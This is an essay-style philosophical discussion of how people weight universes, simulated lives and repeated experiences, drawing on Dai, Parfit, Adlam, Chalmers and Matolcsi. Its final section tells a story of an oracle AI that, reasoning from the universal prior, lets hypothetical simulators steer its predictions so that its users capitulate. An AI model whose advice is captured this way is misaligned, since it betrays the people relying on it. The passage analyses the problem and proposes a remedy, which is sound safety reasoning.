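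He would also find it hard to endorse the switch. Suppose he now gives a weight of one in a million to worlds where wishing wins lotteries, and would spend $10,000 on tickets after the switch. By his present weights, the switch would almost certainly just cost him $10,000, so he has good reason to refuse it, as the juror did with White's pill. But someone who had always had the wishful-thinking prior would judge by that prior and could easily endorse it.

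A bookmaker can exploit someone who weights outcomes by his wishes if the weights change when his wishes do. Suppose that on Monday he hopes it will rain on Saturday and gives rain a weight of 0.9. By Wednesday he has planned a picnic for Saturday, so he gives dry weather a weight of 0.9. A bookmaker can sell him a bet on rain for 0.90 on Monday and a bet on dry weather for 0.90 on Wednesday. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, and only one can win, so he loses 0.80 whatever the weather. If his wishes and weights stayed the same, the bookmaker couldn't guarantee a profit.

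A person who cares only about universe B, like the bettor who turned down Dai's $10 bet, may have a reason for his preference. For example, the experiment in B may have led to a cure for a disease. But if his only reason is that it is B, that is no better than "because it will be a Tuesday". Dai's symmetry argument doesn't help him, because it shows only that people who favour A and people who favour B are in the same position, which they could be even if both preferences were arbitrary.

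Universes A and B have the same history up to the experiment, so he has a counterpart in A with the same preferences. Suppose this counterpart breaks a leg and learns that he is in A. If he starts to care about himself, he is like Parfit's man on a Tuesday, who has to live with a plan he no longer accepts. If he still cares only about B, he must be indifferent to his own broken leg, though it hurts as much as it would in B. He is then consistent in the same way as Chappell's man, but few people would endorse his attitude after imagining it in detail.

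He is also easy to exploit in one respect, because he gives A no weight at all. He has no reason to refuse a bet that loses $10 in A and pays nothing in B, and he would accept it if it paid one cent in B. The first bet fails Wald's test, since refusing it is better in A and no worse in B. Bob would refuse that bet, because he cares more about B but still gives A some weight. So this is an objection to ignoring A completely, but not to caring a million times more about B.

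Discounting slow universes is harder to criticise, because the discount has no sharp cutoff. Under the speed prior, a universe that takes twice as long to compute gets roughly half the weight. This resembles the common bias towards the near future, which Parfit thought might be defensible. Someone who gave full weight to every universe that takes fewer than some number of steps to compute, and half weight to the rest, would be more like the man who favours the next 12 months.

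Even a gradual discount depends on something that doesn't affect how anyone's life feels. (A similar objection applies to caring less about simulated people.) Parfit's clearest cases combine an irrelevant feature with an arbitrary line, so his argument doesn't settle whether a gradual discount is irrational.

A person who discounts slow universes might not endorse the discount after learning that she is probably in one. If every universe she could still affect were equally slow, the discount would divide the value of everything by the same number, so she wouldn't have to care any less about her own broken leg relative to other things. But even after seeing a large quantum computer work, she may refuse to use it, for the sake of counterparts in fast universes who only imagine that it works. She might accept this sacrifice for people she cares about more, but many people would probably decide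 instead that they don't discount slow universes so steeply.

The threat of exploitation does not help her choose a discount, because a bookmaker cannot exploit her if her weights are fixed and coherent, however steep the discount is.

This leaves a problem for anyone without settled weights. Dai's own reservation, that calling the weights values adds another hard problem about values, applies to them. In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he said he didn't know what many of his preferences should be and could find out only by listening to arguments. Another participant thought this made no sense, because a person's arguments start from their preferences. Nesov replied that a person can have a fixed preference without knowing everything about it, just as a program's code determines whether it will ever stop, even if nobody can work out the answer.

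Dai agreed that arguments about what to prefer are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality. If so, someone deciding how much to care about slow universes has more freedom but less guidance if she treats the weights as preferences.

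## Simulated and real universes

In 2002, Dai told Finney that people may weigh universes as they like, and his first example was someone who cares less about what happens in simulations. Such a person might think that she is probably not in a simulation, or that what happens in one matters less. Both thoughts can lead to the same choices, so people easily confuse them, but they need different arguments. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) examines simulation arguments as one of three topics that could upset both the empirical and the normative assumptions of people looking for the most effective ways of doing good.

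### How likely anyone is to be in a simulation

In 2003 Bostrom argued that a civilisation with enough computing power could run vast numbers of detailed simulations of people like its own ancestors. Unless nearly all civilisations die out first or choose not to run them, simulated people far outnumber the rest. To draw a conclusion about any one person, he applied the principle of indifference to people. If *k* real people and *l* simulated people have exactly the experiences a woman is having now, her credence that she is in a simulation should be

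*l* / (*k* + *l*).

With one real person and 999 simulated copies, this comes to 0.999. She can't refine that number by looking around, because all thousand see the same things.

Our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world we see, and if that world is a simulation, the computers that run it may be quite different. But this doesn't justify confidence that we are not in a simulation, because if we aren't in one, our evidence about computers is good and Bostrom's argument still applies.

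In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) accepts that a person *may* be 99.9% confident in this case but denies that rationality requires it. She compares two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is doesn't know a physical fact, namely how long she slept. A biological process determined that, and a doctor could ask the same question about her. But someone who knows that she has an exact duplicate, and wonders which of the two she is, may already know every physical fact. No process assigned her to one body instead of the other, and she can only ask the question by using the word "I".

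Adlam thinks this makes the principle of indifference useless here. When people give equal probabilities to the faces of a die, they are guessing that the rolling process is symmetric, and they can test the guess by rolling the die. Duplicates involve no such process, so there is no guess to test.

Bostrom and others have defended equal credences by pointing to bets. If all thousand people bet that they are in a simulation, 999 of them win. Adlam replies that this is a good reason only for someone who wants as many of the thousand as possible to win. In one of her examples, five copies of a woman are given the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each has to bet on which number she got. They think exactly alike, so they all place the same bet. If they bet on 1, two of the five win, which is the most possible. But the copies spend a year in a coma, during which each gets food in proportion to her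 number, and the woman, like the agent Albert described, may care more about the heavier copies. If their weights end up proportional to their numbers, and she cares about them in proportion to their weight, betting on 10 wins for 10/18 of what she cares about, compared with 2/18 for betting on 1.

If a person gives each copy *i* a weight of *c_i* in her goals, the credence in being copy *i* that best serves those goals is *c_i* divided by the sum of all the weights. She has to choose her goals before she can work out the credence, and the credence adds nothing to them. Adlam concludes that such credences work like the caring measure Greaves proposed for quantum branches. Aiming at true beliefs instead of winnings doesn't help, because she still has to decide how much each copy's true beliefs count.

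Adlam also considers an objection about near certainty. If none of the people who share a woman's experiences are in a simulation, she can be certain that she isn't in one either. If there are 999 real people and a single simulated copy, it seems she should still be almost certain. Adlam answers that the original certainty was about whether experiences like hers can occur in a simulation at all. One simulated copy is enough to show that they can, however many real people there are. This explains why the woman has lost her original reason for certainty, but it has a consequence that is hard to believe. If a billion people share her experiences and only one is in a simulation, then on Adlam's view she could be nearly sure that she is that one without being irrational.

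The argument also applies only to exact duplicates. Adlam says that if the simulated people have different experiences from the real ones, their number matters much less, because a person can ask directly whether her own experiences fit with being in a simulation. But suppose a thousand people have different lives, 999 of them simulated, and nothing in a life reveals which kind it is. Someone who reads a description of one of these lives should presumably bet heavily that it is simulated, and the life described might be her own. The proportion of simulated lives then matters again, through the same reasoning she would apply to anyone else's life. Since people who run simulations would probably want variety, Bostrom's conclusion may survive in this more realistic case even if Adlam is right about duplicates.

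### What a simulated life is worth

Suppose one real woman and her 999 simulated copies each decide whether to spend the evening on some research. The work is tedious and costs each of them 1 unit of utility. In the real world it eventually brings other people 100 units, but the simulations stop at midnight, so nothing comes of it there. The copies think alike, so either all of them do the research or none of them does. If each simulated person counts for *s* times as much as a real one, the research is worth

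(100 − 1) − 999*s* = 99 − 999*s*.

Suppose one real woman and 999 simulated people face the same choice. Acting takes 1 unit of welfare from each of them and gives the real woman 100. If a simulated person's welfare counts *s* times as much as a real person's, acting is worthwhile when *s* is below about 0.099. If simulated people count fully (*s* = 1), the total value of acting is −900, or −0.9 per person. An agent who gives herself one chance in a thousand of being the real woman gets the same expected value, since 0.001 × 100 − 1 = −0.9.

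Someone who confuses the two questions can count the same reason twice. Suppose a woman thinks simulated lives matter a fifth as much as real ones. With *s* at 0.2, the research is worth about −101, so she should take the evening off. But if the same feeling also makes her five times less inclined to believe she is in a simulation, she gives the simulated copies a weight of only 0.04. The research then seems to be worth 59, and she does it.

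Most of the reasons people offer for setting *s* below 1 are claims of fact. One is that people in simulations have less influence. This is true in the example, but the sum already includes it, because the benefit of 100 units appears only in the real world. Lowering *s* for this reason would count it twice. Outside the example, the claim may be false. Dai suggested in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that people might be able to leave some simulations, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs them, and might then end up in a universe much richer than ours.

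Simulations may also be short. That is a reason to count only an hour of pain or pleasure in an hour-long simulation, but not to discount that hour. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* argues that short simulations can even make helping people in the near future more valuable, since every copy's good deed helps somebody before the simulation ends. If each of the thousand women can do 1 unit of good tonight by helping a neighbour, together they do 1 + 999*s* units, compared with 100 units from a project that does good only in the real world. Helping the neighbour is better if *s* is above 0.099, the same threshold as before. If simulated people count fully but the simulations exist only with probability *q*, the expected good is 1 + 999*q*, so a probability of one in ten is enough.

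Whether simulated people are conscious is also a question of fact. If a woman thinks there is an even chance that they feel nothing, she should halve their weight, which is far from enough to make the research worthwhile. To get *s* below 0.099 in this way, she would have to be more than 90% sure that they feel nothing. Her doubt should also affect how likely she thinks it is that she is in a simulation, because a program that feels nothing doesn't have her experiences and so shouldn't be included in Bostrom's *l*.

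Someone could accept all these facts and still care less about a person because she is in a simulation, which is the choice Dai had in mind. This is purely a matter of value. When it comes to pain, this preference seems similar to that of the man who cares about flood victims only within a mile of his home, since where pain happens doesn't change what it is like. Caring less about simulated people is also awkward for someone who doesn't know whether she is in a simulation herself. If all thousand women choose the research because they give simulations little weight, 999 of them give up an evening for a world they aren't in.

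The discount is easier to defend for other goods, such as achievement. Many people value discovering something for the first time, and a simulated rerun of Newton's life adds no new discovery to the world outside. A person could consistently give simulated pain full weight and simulated achievements much less, so *s* need not be a single number.

The usual reason for setting *s* at 1 is that the experiences are the same. This assumes a fact, that running the right program produces the experience, and a value, that only experience matters. Dai denied the second assumption when he argued with Finney that people care about effects they will never see. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that simulated worlds are real, so that if we live in a simulation, our tables and trees exist and are made of computation. If he is right, nobody can discount a simulation because nothing really happens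 there. But this doesn't show that *s* is 1, because people give different weights to things they agree are real, such as their own children and strangers.

### Whether a second identical run counts

The calculation so far includes a separate loss for each of the 999 identical evenings. If repeating an experience adds nothing, a thousand identical tedious evenings are a loss of 1 unit in total. The research is then worth 99, whatever weight simulated people get. Whether repeats count may therefore matter more than the discount on simulated people.

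In Dai's copying experiment of June 2002, his four copies had to choose between two identical, very pleasant experiences and two different ones, one of them slightly less pleasant. Dai proposed that he should think of himself as all four copies at once and compare the two complete outcomes, rather than give each copy a one-in-four chance of being him. On this view, the value of each experience on its own doesn't determine the value of the pair.

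Russell Standish, another contributor to the list, objected that two different experiences are better than a repeated one only for someone who retains the first while having the second, and no copy does. Finney suggested giving the two winning copies different experiences, both very pleasant, to remove any doubt about whether identical ones count twice. Dai thought it could still be rational to prefer the other pair if the two very pleasant experiences were similar enough.

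He also had an evolutionary explanation for wanting variety. If a person's copies seek different experiences, together they will have more knowledge and skills than copies that all do the same thing, which gives the person a competitive advantage. He conceded that this applies only to copies in the same universe. He later withdrew his conclusion about self-sampling, but the question about repeated experiences doesn't depend on it.

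A preference for variety seems reasonable for pleasures but less plausible for pain. If repeated experiences add nothing, someone who runs a program containing an hour of agony a second time harms nobody. But anyone who counts every run needs a way to tell one run from two, and Christiano's example of a computer that splits lengthwise shows how hard that can be. Finney's suggestion of running one world nine times as often faces the same difficulty.

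In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) shows how this choice of values can affect a probability. He uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some people say 1/2, because the coin is fair, and others say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads. If she bets money at every waking, she breaks even at the odds that match a probability of 1/3. With a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, she gains $2 once or loses $1 twice, with equal probability.

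In Matolcsi's version, Sleeping Beauty chooses at each waking between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number generator produces a number below *p*. The value of *p* at which she has no preference is her probability of heads.

If she bets on heads, she has half a chance of one chocolate, which is worth 0.5. If she chooses the generator, she gets a chocolate with probability *p* after heads, and has two such chances after tails. Suppose a second, identical chocolate is worth as much as the first, even though she forgets both. The generator is then worth 0.5*p* + 0.5 × 2*p* = 1.5*p*, and *p* is 1/3. But if the second adds nothing, what matters after tails is the probability of at least one chocolate, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Then

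0.5*p* + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) = 0.5,

which simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, so *p* is about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, *p* is about 0.354. Matolcsi himself thinks the repeat makes things somewhat better but not twice as good. Her attitude to repeated pleasures thus changes her supposed probability for a coin toss, which he considers an unnatural way for probabilities to work.

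A commenter objected that the case is impossible because people can't have exactly the same experience twice. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to perfectly copy an unknown physical state, the commenter argued, and two slightly different chocolates should count as two. Unlike the original problem, which needs only a good drug for erasing memories, this one needs something fantastic. The objection seems right about human sleepers, but it has less force against simulations, because a computer can run the same program twice with exactly the same steps.

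### Giving up probabilities for such questions

Matolcsi concluded that he should not answer "How likely am I to be in a simulation?" with a number. He thinks a probability has to mean something about how one would bet, and he couldn't find a prize that works for every question. Money fails if the event changes what money is worth, as hyperinflation does, and chocolate fails in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A better prize is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, unaffected by anything on Earth. If someone would be equally happy for the planet to appear if hyperinflation happens or with a one in ten chance, her probability of hyperinflation is 0.1. But if the bet is about being in a simulation, one has to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation, and this affects how good the prize is.

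He therefore asks which bet or decision is at stake. For ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, he still uses probabilities, but only on the assumption that he isn't in a simulation.

Matolcsi makes this assumption even though he thinks simulations are common. He argues that we seem to live at a crucial time, when our species will either spread through space or die out, and that very little of a universe's usable energy ever goes into the minds of people living at such a time. He thinks simulations of these people would far outnumber the originals even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on them. In an earlier post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he guessed that he was probably in a short simulation that would end when he finished writing, perhaps with a message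 of thanks in the sky. Yet he would turn down a $100 bet on seeing the message, because the money would be worthless if the simulation was about to end.

Matolcsi acts as if he is in the real world because his decisions would matter much more there. A real-world decision at a crucial time may affect how people use a large part of the universe, while people in a simulation usually control only what its makers allow. This argument doesn't require discounting simulated lives. In the research example, the work is worth doing even if *s* is 1, as long as it brings more than 1,000 units in the real world, and he thinks the real stakes are far larger than that. More simulations would raise this threshold, but the civilisations that run them spend only part of their resources on them, so he expects the real stakes to be larger overall.

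The reasoning works for someone who wants to do as much good as possible in total. Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for a selfish person, who gains nothing from what her real counterpart achieves. The reasoning also requires a way of adding up good and bad across universes. If the universes are infinite in number or size, the totals may have no definite value without a weighting.

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he treats that weighting as part of his morality. He thinks only about 0.1% of his concern is weighted by how mathematically simple a world's laws are. The rest is weighted in many other ways, such as by how dramatic, beautiful or good the world is. But he also considers where his actions make a difference. A very dramatic world would probably contain dragons that defy gravity, but he sees all objects fall at the same rate. He could still affect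 dramatic worlds if the ruler of one had created an orderly world like ours for some purpose, but he would have no idea what to do about it. He estimates that about 99% of his influence over what he values goes through worlds that are roughly what they seem. For the sake of the other 1%, he thinks he should try to become wiser and more virtuous, and maybe call his grandparents a little more often.

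Matolcsi says that he more or less made these numbers up, but his method is close to the account of learning that Dai gave Finney, in which observation changes what people can affect but not what they care about. The method also faces the difficulty Kokotajlo raised, because someone who started with different concerns and different guesses about their influence could use it to justify quite different behaviour.

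Readers of the first post raised several objections. One doubted that problems with particular theories of probability are a reason to stop using probabilities. If a theory implies that we are probably in short simulations, we could conclude that the theory is wrong, or that we should take such simulations more seriously. A second reader thought that bets only add confusion, because they involve utilities as well as probabilities. A third argued that when people wonder whether Bigfoot is in the next room, they are guessing about Bigfoot, not about what an ideal predictor with the universal prior would predict, and that we can see a probability of 50% is silly without settling on a universal machine.

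Matolcsi had also tried to explain expectation in terms of bets. On his account, anticipating an event means spending time planning for it, and being surprised means ending up in a situation one didn't plan for. A commenter replied that people have reasons for betting as they do, and that anticipation is closer to those reasons than the bets are. This seems right, because people can plan for events they don't expect. A careful homeowner might have a detailed plan for a fire and would still be surprised if one broke out.

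One reader held that probabilities are simply caring measures, and Matolcsi largely agreed. Another replied that he expects the sun to rise tomorrow because he finds the norms behind induction intuitive, not because he cares more about worlds where it does. Evidence and logic may not fully determine either his norms or his values, but he thought it confusing to call both "caring". This objection is stronger for sunrises, where there is something to anticipate, than for someone who wonders which of a thousand identical people she is. If Adlam is right, there is no process she could be forming an expectation about.

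### Simulators and the universal prior

Simulations cause a further problem for anyone who predicts with the universal prior. Christiano raised the problem, and Matolcsi explains it with a story about an oracle, a machine that only makes predictions. During a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation, people ask the oracle whether their president will later approve of having gone to war or of having given in. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute, whose makers want oracles everywhere to favour the aliens. In such a simulation, the president will seem to approve if people give in, so the oracle predicts approval for giving in, and the people in the real world give in.

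The universal prior can lead to the same result even if there are few simulations. If simulators live in a universe with short laws and run their simulation where a short program can find it, the simulation may outweigh the real situation.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake in the story was asking the oracle for a probability without considering how much was at stake in each case. In the discussion of that post, he argued that simulators can distort a person's probabilities about where she is, but can't distort expected values in the same way. Little depends on what a copy of her does in a tiny simulation, and if the simulators promise her something substantial outside it, they are offering her a fair trade.

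Calling the weights preferences isn't enough to block the influence of simulators. Someone who cares about each moment in proportion to the universal prior will care a great deal about even a tiny simulation if a short program can locate it. Matolcsi avoids this by refusing to let tricks that make something easier to locate affect his concern. He says he would not care more about a civilisation's people if it built the largest obelisk in the universe, even though a short program could then pick it out. He can make this exception because he treats the weights as his own values, whereas someone who believes that the universal prior is the real measure can't reject its results just because she dislikes them.
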